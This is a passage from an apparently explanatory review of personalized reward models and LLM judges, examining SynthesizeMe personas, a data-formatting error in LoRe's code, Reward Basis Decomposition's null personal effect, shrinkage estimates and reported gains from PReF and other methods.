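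Other results fit this reading less well. The two Gemini 2.5 models gained 1.7 and 1.3 points on PRISM, and in tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, SynthesizeMe raised the accuracy of o3, a strong reasoning model from OpenAI, from 64.47% to 67.73% on Chatbot Arena.

Accuracy also improved as users supplied more choices. With the 70B judge on Chatbot Arena, each additional choice between 2 and 15 added about 0.8 points, and five choices were enough to beat the plain judge. Ryan and colleagues expect the method to keep improving as people continue to use a system. Personal information in the prompts could explain the trend, but so could other factors. Each point on their graph includes only users with at least that many choices, so the mix of users changes as the number of choices rises. Longer records also give the judge more examples of how people in general choose. Giving the judge 15 choices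 made by a different user would show how much of the improvement depends on personal information.

On PRISM, accuracy did not rise in the same way. Ryan and colleagues point out that its participants held only five or six conversations each, so extra comparisons are often about the same topic.

*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) evaluates a judge in the style of SynthesizeMe on a different kind of task, choosing between candidate news headlines for a particular writer. The judge's accuracy was 49.9%, no better than guessing. However, the judge was a small model, and the correct answer was the headline that shared more wording with the writer's own, so the experiment did not involve users' choices.

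### What the personas contain

Before PRISM participants used a language model in the study, they wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from one. Ryan and colleagues checked the personas against these statements by having GPT-4o-mini decide whether a persona was a strong match, meaning that it fitted several of the stated preferences.

Of the personas written by the 70B model, 56.1% strongly matched their own user, but 46–47% also strongly matched a randomly chosen user. The difference is statistically significant, so the personas contain some information about their users. Personas written by the 8B model matched their own users 50.2% of the time, which was not significantly better than random pairing.

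A small calculation shows how little the 70B personas distinguish between people. Suppose GPT-4o-mini had to pick out a participant's own persona from a pair that included a stranger's. It takes the one that matches the statement, and flips a coin if both match or neither does. Its expected accuracy, taking 46.5% as the random rate, would be

$$50\% + \frac{56.1\% - 46.5\%}{2} = 54.8\%.$$

Without the random pairings for comparison, 56.1% could have seemed respectable, as the ratings in Forer's classroom did. The personas may not be the only cause, because if many participants asked for accurate and unbiased answers, even an excellent persona would match many strangers' statements.

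The personas' themes suggest the same thing. Ryan and colleagues grouped the Chatbot Arena personas with LLooM, a tool that uses a language model to find themes in texts. The largest groups were analytical depth (93 personas), structured information (82), curious learner (79), accuracy and precision (73), balanced perspectives (60), and clear and concise (46). Creativity had 35, practical advice 22, humor 8, and social and environmental concerns 8. The counts for all 13 groups total 581, far more than the benchmark's 131 Chatbot Arena users, so some personas probably belong to several groups or some users have several personas.

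The six largest groups account for three quarters of the total, and few users would object to being called curious learners who value accuracy. Ryan and colleagues describe the groups as fairly diverse, however, and some preferences could distinguish users. A liking for humor or environmental themes could set a user apart, and a preference for brevity can conflict with one for depth.

The paper prints the personas that ten models wrote for one randomly chosen PRISM participant. Most describe someone who values helpful, clear and informative answers. The more specific details are often topics, such as recipes and football culture, and a topic doesn't determine which of two answers about it the person will prefer.

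When the personas do describe tastes, they sometimes conflict. In the Llama 3.1 8B persona, the participant prefers practical answers to overly detailed ones, but in the Llama 3.3 70B persona, the same participant appreciates detail. The Qwen3-32B persona includes a preference for concise yet thorough explanations. This is as hard to contradict as Forer's sketch, which called its reader sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved.

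The persona by Gemini 2.5 Pro describes a user who wants personalized and interactive responses, appreciates contemporary approaches, and cares about art and creating positive change. These phrases closely follow the instruction that MIPROv2 produced for the 70B model from other people's data. The conversations that the ten personas mention are instead about a kale salad, a television series on Wrexham's football club and organised religion. Part of the persona therefore seems to come from the instruction rather than the participant's choices, and the same phrases could appear in anyone's persona.

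Training the model that writes the profiles may reduce the problem. In an example from *POPI* (2025), an untrained model wrote long, generic summaries of both a child's and an expert's preferences. After training, its summaries were short and clearly distinguished the two.

### How the first step can remove unusual choices

The method's first step may be one reason the personas are generic. A language model that knows nothing about the user predicts each choice, and the program discards the choices the model gets wrong. The discarded choices may include the ones that set the user apart. This explanation is an inference from the algorithm, and Ryan and colleagues did not test it.

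Information theory offers a way to measure what could be lost. If a model gave probability $p$ to the option that a user went on to choose, the choice carries

$$-\log_2 p \text{ bits}$$

of surprise. An expected choice carries little and an unexpected one a lot. Take an invented user with ten choices, and suppose that a population model gave these probabilities to the options the user picked:

| Probability of the user's choice | Number of choices | Bits per choice | Total bits |
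|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.15 | 1.06 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.32 | 4.64 |
| All choices | 10 | | 6.44 |

Two of the ten choices carry about 4.6 of the 6.4 bits. The number of bits in a choice also limits how much a profile can help predict it. If a profile raises the probability of a choice from $p$ to $p'$, the improvement is $\log_2(p'/p)$, which can't exceed $-\log_2 p$ because $p'$ is at most 1. A profile can therefore gain at most 0.15 bits on each of the seven expected choices and 2.32 on each of the two unexpected ones. Not all of that surprise reflects the user's preferences, since clicking the wrong button also produces a surprising choice.

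Suppose the two unexpected choices came from a dislike of bullet points. A model that accounted for this dislike would have given each of them a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.2. It would have made the same predictions for the other eight choices, so those eight provide no evidence of the dislike. The two unexpected choices favour this explanation over ordinary taste by a factor of $(0.8/0.2)^2 = 16$.

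A judge that predicted like the population model would get only those two choices wrong, and the program would discard them. The persona writer would then see only eight ordinary choices, which general merits such as clarity are enough to explain. In Mindstone's *SynthesizeMe*, the transcript of a talk about the method, the speaker says that the program keeps only choices that agree with the reasoning, to avoid confusing the model. The choices it discards may be the most useful ones for a user with unusual tastes.

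The real judge is much less accurate than a population model, which counts against this explanation. The plain 70B judge gets only 56.69% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons right, so it must also misjudge many ordinary choices and guess some unusual ones correctly. If it guessed at random, each choice would be kept half the time, so on average half of the 4.6 bits would remain. With a better judge, the loss would be more selective.

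The repeated trials also offer some protection, because they use different subsets of the choices and the program selects the set that best predicts the validation choices. If an unusual choice survives in one trial and reflects a lasting taste, the program is more likely to select that set. But the median Chatbot Arena user in the benchmark has seven comparisons, which leaves only one or two for validation. If ten independent trials were each as accurate as the plain judge, there would be a 98% chance that at least one would get two validation choices right by luck. The check is more meaningful on PRISM, where the median user has 22 comparisons, which leaves about four for validation.

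The third step, in which the model predicts again using the persona, can also bring back unusual choices. A persona that mentions the dislike of bullet points would help the model get those two choices right, and they could then become examples for the judge. But the program no longer revises the persona at this point, so the dislike must already be in it.

The prompts can also include up to four past choices without any reasoning attached. SynthesizeMe uses the software library DSPy, whose standard routine fills spare places with examples that did not pass the prediction test, according to the documentation page *BootstrapFewShot family*. Ryan and colleagues don't specify which routine they used. If they used this one, some discarded choices could have reached the judge, which might help explain why the examples improved its accuracy when the persona did not. A simpler explanation is that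 examples of anyone's choices help a weak judge.

Two experiments could decide between these possibilities. Researchers could write one persona from the surviving choices and another from the full record, and compare how well each predicts the user's later choices. They could also give the judge another user's examples and see whether its accuracy falls.

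## Removing the personal part of a reward model

When a reward model stores each user's tastes as numbers, researchers can remove the personal part, which they can't do with a written persona. Eldagla and colleagues fitted such a model to PRISM and Community Alignment, then set every personal number to zero, and its accuracy hardly changed.

Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, is a modified version of an earlier one called LoRe, short for low-rank reward modeling.

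### How LoRe represents a user

Ten choices are far too few to fit a reward model from scratch. The language model that LoRe builds on describes each answer with 4,096 numbers, and a separate reward model for each user would need a weight for every one of them. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, instead learn a few reward directions from everybody's choices together, and describe each user by the weight they put on each direction:

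$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V w_u, \qquad w_{u,k} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k} = 1.$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is the list of 4,096 numbers, the $K$ columns of $V$ are the shared directions, known as the basis, and $w_u$ holds the user's weights. If one direction favoured detail and another brevity, a user might put 0.7 on the first and 0.3 on the second, though in practice the directions are unlabelled. For a new user, LoRe freezes $V$ and fits only the $K$ weights. Recommender systems use the same idea to predict a person's ratings from a few of their own and many from other people.

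In the published results, LoRe predicted 71.0% of held-out choices on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a population model, even though it had fewer than four training examples per user on average.

### A formatting error that gave away the answers

When Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's released code, they found an error in how it prepared the data. The code stored the chosen answer as text but the rejected answer as a list. When it converted the list to text, the rejected answer had brackets and quotation marks around it. The rejected answer was therefore identifiable by its formatting in every pair, in both the training and held-out data.

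Held-out accuracy was about 98% with this error. Once Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way, it fell to about 59%, roughly what the pretrained reward model achieves without fitting. They also dropped 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because these had no rejected answer. The code had represented the missing answer as a pair of empty brackets.

The brackets marked the losing answer for every user, and all the directions in the basis converged on the one that detects brackets. Setting the personal weights to a common value would presumably have left the accuracy near 98%, which would have revealed that the error had nothing to do with individual users. Comparing the results only with the pretrained model, however, would have shown a huge apparent gain from personalization.

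The error's contribution to the published 71.0% is less clear, since that figure is far below 98%. Eldagla and colleagues, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, report that the error did affect the published numbers. They also corrected a second mistake. LoRe is supposed to keep its basis close to the pretrained model's reward direction, but the code had loaded an unrelated column of numbers from inside the network.

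Two other teams have tested LoRe on PRISM and found no gain over a population model. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, measured 63.0% for LoRe and 64.4% for the population model. Lee and colleagues, who used a much smaller language model, measured 60.0% and 60.1%. Both teams report modest gains for their own factorized models. Cai and colleagues also tested LoRe on Reddit summaries, where users supplied more data (50 to 150 training pairs each), and found that it beat the population model by about half a point.

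### Splitting the weights in two

Reward Basis Decomposition keeps the shared basis but writes each user's weights as a population term plus a personal deviation, $w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$, and allows negative weights. With a single direction, LoRe has to give every user a weight of 1, so everyone receives the same scores. Reward Basis Decomposition can give one user a weight of 1 and another a weight of −1, so that the second dislikes whatever the first likes.

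To fit the model, Eldagla and colleagues minimise

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{u}\sum_{\Delta \in \mathcal{D}_u} \log \sigma\big(\Delta^{\top}V(\bar{w}+\delta_u)\big) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{pop}}\,\lVert V\bar{w}\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\delta}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\lVert V\delta_u\rVert^2 .$$

$\Delta$ is the chosen answer's list of numbers minus the rejected answer's, $\mathcal{D}_u$ is the set of user $u$'s pairs, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of all users' pairs, and $N$ is the number of users. The first term is small when the model gives high probability to the recorded choices. The other two penalize the size of the shared direction and of the personal deviations. A deviation stays in the fitted model only if it improves the predictions by more than its penalty.

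The individual columns of $V$ have no fixed meaning in this model. Doubling a column and halving its weights changes no prediction, and neither does mixing the columns and adjusting the weights to match. The data do determine the population direction $V\bar{w}$ and each user's direction $V(\bar{w}+\delta_u)$, so Eldagla and colleagues analyse only these.

### Accuracy without the personal terms

The main test used 200 Community Alignment users, each with at least 50 pairs (median 225). One conversation turn can yield several pairs, so Eldagla and colleagues held out whole turns to keep related pairs from appearing in both training and testing. The pretrained reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right on 64.0% of the held-out pairs.

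Reward Basis Decomposition scored 3.0 points above this, while LoRe, run on the corrected data, scored 3.2 points below it. LoRe had memorised its training pairs, with 99.5% accuracy on them and 61% on new ones. Reward Basis Decomposition had 72.5% accuracy on its training pairs and 67% on new ones.

Setting every user's personal part, $\delta_u$, to zero lowered accuracy by only 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 between runs. The population direction therefore accounts for the whole improvement. Predicting a user's choices with a randomly chosen user's direction also caused almost no loss of accuracy on either Community Alignment or PRISM.

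With a single direction, the personal deviations rarely changed a user's predictions. A deviation can do so only by making the total weight negative, which reverses all of the predictions, and this happened in 13 of 1,000 fits to individual users.

The leftover population direction was a good population model, even though it was not fitted to work alone. In a separate fit, it got 70.5% of Community Alignment pairs and 63.3% of PRISM pairs right, compared with 64.9% and 57.6% for the best single direction that Eldagla and colleagues fitted by ordinary logistic regression. A poor population model would have made the personal terms look more useful than they are.

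The penalty on the deviations is a more serious worry, because a strong enough penalty would force them to zero regardless of what the users were like. Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths from 0 to 16, and the personal contribution stayed within noise at every one. With no penalty, it was −0.12 points (standard deviation 0.24).

They also found no personal gain among the users with the most data, either the 141 with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that predict how individual annotators will label texts. The models' predictions were significantly better for annotators who agreed more with other annotators, but not for those who had supplied more labels. This evidence is correlational, but it is what one would expect if such models mostly learn the majority's opinions.

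### New users with only a few choices

LoRe's main claimed advantage is quick adaptation to new users, so Eldagla and colleagues tested that separately. They fitted the model to 140 users, froze $V$ and $\bar{w}$, and learned only a deviation for each of 60 new users. The population direction alone scored 66.6% on the new users, 2.9 points above the pretrained model, so it worked as well for them as for the users it was fitted to.

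| Choices from each new user | Accuracy with the personal deviation (%) | Change from the population direction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4 | −1.24 ± 1.29 |
| 10 | 65.5 | −1.14 ± 0.97 |
| 25 | 66.3 | −0.34 ± 0.36 |
| 50 | 66.1 | −0.53 ± 0.34 |

Adaptation lowered accuracy at every size. The loss of 1.24 points after five choices is no larger than the spread over three runs, so its exact size means little. Still, a system that ignored the new users' choices would have done at least as well. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the losses to deviations that fit noise in the few choices.

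### How far a few choices should move an estimate

Shrinkage is a standard statistical remedy for noisy estimates from small samples. It pulls each individual's estimate towards the population average, more strongly when there is less data.

Take one taste, such as a liking for short answers, and suppose that each choice gives a noisy reading of it. Let $m$ be the population average, $t^2$ the variance of people's true tastes around it, and $s^2$ the variance of the noise in one reading. If a user's $n$ readings average $\bar{x}$, the best estimate of that user's taste is

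$$\hat{\theta} = W\bar{x} + (1-W)\,m, \qquad W = \frac{n t^2}{n t^2 + s^2}.$$

The weight $W$ on the user's own record is 0 when there is no data and approaches 1 as data accumulates. Insurers have used the same formula since the 1960s to decide how much a customer's own claims should change their premium. Cronbach's advice to teachers rests on the same reasoning. *PEBS* (2026) applies shrinkage to individual raters in reward models.

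Suppose $t^2 = 0.25$ and $s^2 = 4$, so a single choice is mostly noise. The last three columns show the expected squared error of three ways to estimate the user's taste.

| Choices | Weight $W$ | Population average | User's own average | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

After five choices, estimating a user's taste from their record alone is more than three times worse than ignoring the record. The shrunken estimate is better than either, but it still gives about three quarters of the weight to the population average. If the user's choices suggest a taste one point away from the average, the estimate moves by only 0.24 points. A nearly generic estimate can therefore be the right response to so little data, even for a user with unusual tastes.

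This is harder to do in a written profile. A sentence such as "prefers short answers" is either in the profile or not, and a judge may give it full weight when the evidence justifies only a quarter of that. A profile writer could add "there is weak evidence that", but a judge may still not give the sentence the right weight.

Properly shrunken estimates should on average be no worse than the population average, so the losses with new users suggest either bad luck or too little shrinkage. The fitting formula may have caused too little shrinkage, because it averages the prediction term over pairs but the penalty over users. When every user has five pairs instead of 50, the penalty is ten times weaker relative to a single pair, whereas the formula for $W$ assumes that it stays the same. If the adaptation step used the same averaging, it gave five choices as much total weight, relative to the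 penalty, as 50.

Thin data is a less likely explanation for the result for the original 200 users. They had a median of 225 pairs, about 135 of them for training, which would give a weight of 0.89 in this example. Pairs from the same turn overlap, so these pairs hold less information than 135 separate choices would, but the record is still long. The weight would fall to 0.25 only if the variance in true tastes were about 0.01 instead of 0.25. Either the differences between these users were very small compared with the noise in their choices, or the model could not represent those differences.

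### Planted preferences

Eldagla and colleagues created artificial preferences to check that the method can find personal preferences at all. For each of 60 prompts, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 20 answers, one high and one low in each of ten qualities. They then invented 60 users, who each liked a few of the qualities and disliked a few others, and computed which answers each user would choose.

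All the invented users judged the same answers. If each user had received answers written for them, training could have produced a single direction that identified those answers, and the test would not have required any information about individuals. Users disagreed about which answer was better in 37% of the distinct pairs, so no population model could predict every user's preferences correctly.

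| What makes the prediction | Accuracy on new prompts (%) |
|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 48.0 |
| One global direction | 52.2 |
| Another user's direction | 57.7 |
| The user's own direction | 91.1 |
| The true planted direction | 100.0 |

These figures come from one split of the data. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction beat another user's by 40 points, but by roughly zero for the real users.

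The method clearly can find strong personal preferences, but the planted ones may have been unusually easy to find. With only a single shared direction, Reward Basis Decomposition already reached 89.0%. Such a model can only sort users into those who like something and those who dislike it, so most of the planted disagreement must have run along one line between two opposed camps. Real tastes are probably less tidy. Even here, the method assigned about half of the users to somebody else's planted direction when it had to say who was who. (LoRe scored 50.9% with one direction and 88.8% with two, because two opposite directions with positive weights can do the work of one with a negative weight.)

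A second control used the real PRISM answers. Eldagla and colleagues picked a direction in the 4,096 numbers and removed any existing preference along it. They then added an artificial preference, positive for half of the users and negative for the other half. With 15 pairs per user, about as many as PRISM participants supplied, held-out accuracy rose from 54% without the artificial preference to 83% with it. Accuracy was 88% with the users' own directions and 57% with a single global direction. The results were almost the same whether the chosen direction was random or represented confidence or fluency.

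So 15 pairs are enough to detect a preference of this strength, but the preference was very strong. The added signal was half as long as the typical difference between two answers. If such a difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, its component along any one direction would typically be 1/64 of its length, which is 32 times smaller than the added signal. This comparison is rough because real differences are not spread evenly. The other reported strength was eight times greater, so it remains unclear how weak a preference the method can detect.

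### What the shared direction tracks

Since the population direction accounts for the whole gain, Eldagla and colleagues tried to find out what it rewards. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of answers that differ in one quality, such as confidence, and took the average difference between the paired answers as the direction for that quality. They measured the cosine between each of 11 such directions and the population direction, which is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

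The population direction leaned towards confidence (0.077), helpfulness (0.065), fluency (0.062), diversity (0.060) and formatting (0.053). Removing the part of the direction shared with the pretrained reward model left all five statistically significant. Length did not explain the result, since choosing the answer with more words was right only 50.8% of the time. Apart from diversity, the list resembles the generic profile of a user who likes helpful, fluent and well-formatted answers.

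The labels are uncertain, partly because the cosines are tiny. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so 0.077 is significant but accounts for very little of the population direction.

The labels also depend on which language model wrote the examples. A second model wrote examples from the same instructions for six of the qualities, not including helpfulness, and the two versions of each quality had an average cosine of 0.67. The cosine was 0.93 for formatting, 0.76 for confidence and −0.25 for repetition, where the two versions were weakly opposed even though both sets of examples looked correct to a reader. Diversity was no longer significant with the second model's examples.

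Several labels may also describe much the same thing. The 11 qualities amount to about 3.5 independent directions by one measure, and the directions for safety and values have a cosine of 0.98. This makes a lean towards helpfulness hard to distinguish from a lean towards good answers in general.

Finally, population directions fitted to different users can differ considerably and still make similar predictions. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 users into two halves and fitted a direction to each. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores for new pairs had a correlation of 0.92 and their accuracy was nearly identical.

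A taste that everyone in one dataset shares can also be partly absent from another, because the people, the prompts or the answers they chose between differ. The direction fitted to PRISM was right on 59.8% of Community Alignment pairs, worse than the pretrained reward model's 63.6%.

### Preferences that the test could miss

Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from the personal terms in their setup, but they do not conclude that users have no individual preferences. Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment to support models of differing preferences, so it would be surprising if its users had none.

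All the experiments used one pretrained reward model and kept its description of each answer frozen. If that description leaves out a feature that some users care about, such as a particular kind of joke, no choice of weights can recover it. A model trained to predict what people like on average may well discard features that people disagree about.

The model is also restricted to one direction per user for all prompts. It would poorly fit someone who wants short answers about recipes and long ones about physics, unless the frozen description happened to combine length with topic. Two users could differ greatly in preferences like these and still have nearly the same best single direction.

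Small preferences could also be lost in the average. Scores varied by 0.19 points between runs, so a personal gain of perhaps 0.3 or 0.4 points could go undetected, and that spread doesn't include the uncertainty from sampling only 200 users. If a fifth of the comparisons were contested, an overall gain of 0.4 points could come from a gain of 2 points on the contested ones. The repeated judgments in Community Alignment could help to check this.

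Other kinds of models show hints of a personal signal. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the individually tuned chatbot gave the participant's favourite first response in 31.8% of trials and the pooled one in 28.5%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Adjusting for length reduced the pooled model's advantage over the ordinary model more than it reduced the individually tuned model's, which is consistent with a small individual benefit beyond longer answers. Unlike Reward Basis Decomposition, this method also retrained the language model.

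*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) examines cases where a person disagrees with the majority. Its annotators disagreed with the consensus label on 20% of harmlessness items and 23% of helpfulness items. The model, which imitates individual annotators from examples of their judgments, disagreed with the consensus 12 to 15 percentage points more often on items where the annotator also disagreed. The paper treats this as evidence of individual signal, since a perfect consensus predictor would never match the annotator on such items. But an imperfect consensus predictor would also tend to deviate from the consensus on ambiguous items, where any annotator is more likely to disagree. Giving the model another annotator's examples would distinguish between the two explanations.

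## Personal reward models that report large gains

The null result on PRISM and Community Alignment is hard to reconcile with several studies in which personal reward models beat a population model, in one case by 37 points. The largest gains come from simulated users, whom researchers designed to have different tastes. Most gains on real people's choices are about 2 to 5 points.

### Fitting a new user from a few answers

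PReF, short for Personalization via Reward Factorization, scores answers with a weighted mix of shared reward functions. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write user $u$'s reward as

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y).$$

A neural network computes the $J$ base functions $\phi_j$ (six or eight in the main tests), and $\lambda_{u,j}$ is user $u$'s weight on the $j$-th. LoRe has nearly the same form, but PReF, like Reward Basis Decomposition, allows negative weights.

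PReF first learns the base functions from a table of choices, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Singular value decomposition finds a few patterns that roughly reproduce the table. Training then adjusts the functions and weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. The method needs data in which many users judge the same pairs.

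For a new user, PReF fits only the weights, as LoRe does, but it also picks the questions. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the list of differences between two answers on the base functions. After $t$ answers, PReF computes the matrix

$$H = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \sigma'(\lambda^{\top}\Delta\phi_s)\,\Delta\phi_s\Delta\phi_s^{\top} + \beta I,$$

and looks for a pair that makes $\Delta\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\Delta\phi$ large. Here $\lambda$ holds the current weights, $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic curve and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. $H$ grows in the directions that earlier questions have tested, so the rule favours differences the user has said little about. If the first pairs differed mainly in length, the next might differ in formality. With this rule, 15 answers were worth more than 40 answers to random questions.

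Shenfeld and colleagues evaluate predictions with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model's score gap (first answer minus second) is larger for a random pair in which the user preferred the first answer than for a random pair in which the user preferred the second. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF's AUC was 10–15% higher than that of a single reward model (the same network with one base function). A separate model trained for each user needed over 500 comparisons from that person to reach full performance, about 25 times as many as PReF.

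But GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, simulated all the users in these tests. In one dataset, Attributes, each of 84 users had two traits, such as preferring concise answers and humorous ones. The traits came from seven opposed pairs, in every combination. On length, for example, 12 users wanted verbose answers, 12 wanted concise ones and 60 had no stated preference. The opposed preferences cancel exactly, so a population model can learn nothing from them. The answers were also easy to tell apart, because GPT-4o wrote them to display contrasting traits.

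The other dataset used the profiles of real PRISM participants, but GPT-4o again made the choices. Shenfeld and colleagues kept only controversial prompts and had a language model revise one answer in each pair to suit a randomly chosen participant. They told GPT-4o to ignore which answer was better in general and consider only which was better for the given user. That removes much of the shared taste that influences real participants' choices.

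A small experiment tested PReF with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. PReF estimated each volunteer's weights from 15 choices. The volunteers then compared GPT-4o's ordinary answers with revised versions that PReF had selected for them. They preferred the revised versions 67% of the time (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Some almost always preferred them, while others were close to indifferent.

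Volunteers preferred PReF's selected answers to GPT-4o's first drafts, but this doesn't show that the selection had to be personal. PReF picked each answer from a large pool of revisions, and a population model picking from the same pool might also have beaten the first drafts. Selecting answers with another volunteer's weights would have been an easy way to test this.

### How the advantage depends on disagreement

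*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets with different amounts of disagreement among users. P-SOUPS contains simulated users with opposed preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. In PersonalLLM, eight existing reward models stand in for eight users. TL;DR contains human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts, and the comparison uses only those from the five most prolific annotators.

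They measured disagreement in three ways: the share of pairs on which anyone disagrees with the majority, the share on which at least 30% do, and how often each user agrees with the majority. The last three rows below give pairwise accuracy with the largest training sets. "Personalized RM", the best method on average, learns a code for each user and is trained to predict choices both with that code and with a generic one.

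| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with any dissent | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs with at least 30% dissent | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Users' agreement with the majority | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| Population model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Personalized RM | 86% | 88% | 68% |

Personalized RM's advantage over the population model falls from 37 points on P-SOUPS to 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on TL;DR. Dong and colleagues conclude that a dataset's properties predict how much personalization can help. The first row of the table fits that conclusion, but the second does not, because TL;DR has more sharply divided pairs than PersonalLLM. With only three datasets, the pattern is suggestive at best.

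On P-SOUPS, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right only 51–59% of the time, so no population model could have done well. On TL;DR, such a model would be right 81–87% of the time (a somewhat inflated figure, since each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority), but the population model tested was right only 64% of the time. So most of its errors on TL;DR came from failing to learn what the annotators had in common, and a better population model might gain more than any personal one has so far.

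A model that is given the user's identity may not use it. One method, which simply put the user's ID in front of the prompt, was about as accurate as the population model, scoring 50% on P-SOUPS, 72% on PersonalLLM and 61% on TL;DR.

The test with new PersonalLLM users had a better result. Group Preference Optimization, a method that trains a small network to infer preferences from examples, reached 83% accuracy after 30 choices and 85% after 100, while the population model stayed at 74%. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user gave only 73–75%.

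#### Users who disagree with the majority

Average accuracy can hide a user whose choices the model systematically gets wrong. User 8 in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The population model correctly predicted only 35% of that user's choices, so reversing every prediction would have been right 65% of the time.

A separate model raised accuracy for user 8 to 71%, and Group Preference Optimization raised it to 81%. Personalized RM reached only 57%, despite its high average. Group Preference Optimization, however, fell below chance for two other users (46% and 49%). The average gain across users is therefore a poor measure of how much personalization helps the people with the most to gain. But user 8 is a reward model, not a person, and people who disagree with the majority this consistently may be rare.

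#### The cost to safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax", a loss of general ability when a reward model learns individual tastes. They took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, trained it further on each dataset, and tested it on RewardBench, where it has to give the better of two answers a higher score.

| Model | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
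| Before further training | 92% | 84% |
| P-SOUPS, population model | 70% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | 82% | 77% |
| PersonalLLM, population model | 83% | 75% |
| PersonalLLM, separate models | 88% | 83% |
| TL;DR, population model | 87% | 83% |
| TL;DR, separate models | 93% | 84% |

The losses are real, but "personalization tax" seems the wrong name for them, because the population model lost more than the separate models did on all three datasets. On P-SOUPS, it lost 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning, compared with 10 and 7 for the separate models. Further training on these preferences appears to cause the losses, and pooling contradictory preferences makes them worse.

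### Gains on choices made by people

Variational reward factorization, the method of Lee and colleagues, also mixes shared reward functions, but it keeps track of how uncertain each user's tastes are. A network turns each past choice $i$ into an estimate $\mu_i$ of the user's position in a space of preferences, with a variance $\sigma_i^2$. The method combines them as

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2},$$

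so clearer choices count for more, and the uncertainty shrinks as choices accumulate. Each base function has its own position and spread in the same space, and the user gives most weight to the nearest ones. In training, a pair counts for less when the base functions relevant to the user disagree about it.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated users and on people. Their version of PersonalLLM gives each simulated user a mixture of ten reward models. In the most diverse setting, most users follow just one of the ten.

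| Data | Population model | Variational reward factorization | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | 90.4% | 95.3% | 4.9 |
| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse | 91.1% | 95.1% | 4.0 |
| PersonalLLM, nearly uniform | 94.7% | 96.6% | 1.9 |
| TL;DR (people, 150 training pairs per user) | 60.9% | 62.9% | 2.0 |
| PRISM (people) | 60.1% | 61.8% | 1.7 |

The population model gets 90.4% even in the "very diverse" setting, probably because each pair consists of the user's highest- and lowest-scoring answers out of eight, and the ten reward models must often agree on such extremes. The 4.9-point gain is large because it removes about half of the population model's errors.

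Four other personal methods, including LoRe and PReF, did worse than the population model on all three versions of PersonalLLM. On the most diverse version, PReF reached 94.4% for users in its training data but only 81.1% for new users, compared with 90.5% for the population model. The new users supplied about nine pairs each, which were not selected by PReF.

Personalization may not account for all of the 1.7-point gain over the population model on PRISM. Removing either of two terms from the training formula lowered accuracy to 58.2%, so technical choices can change accuracy by more than that gain. On new PRISM users, the method's lead over its best rival was largest, at 1.9 points, when it had seen only one choice from each user. Lee and colleagues credit the shared base functions with making good use of so little data. But one choice reveals very little about a person, so the method may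 instead have learned shared taste better than its rivals.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues report larger gains in predicting people's choices with P-GenRM, a personal reward model that uses written profiles. The model reads three of the user's past choices, writes a profile for the current prompt, turns the profile into a weighted list of criteria, and scores both answers against the list. A user can therefore have one profile for music recommendations and another for moral questions.

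Training had three stages. The model first learned to imitate analyses by OpenAI's o3, filtered for quality. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for picking the user's choice and for criteria that covered the user's stated or inferred wishes. The last stage gradually added harder cases.

| Base model and data | Population model | P-GenRM | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Chatbot Arena | 67.21% | 72.68% | 5.47 |
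| 8B, PRISM | 63.27% | 65.32% | 2.05 |
| 70B, Chatbot Arena | 71.12% | 73.42% | 2.30 |
| 70B, PRISM | 63.44% | 66.21% | 2.77 |

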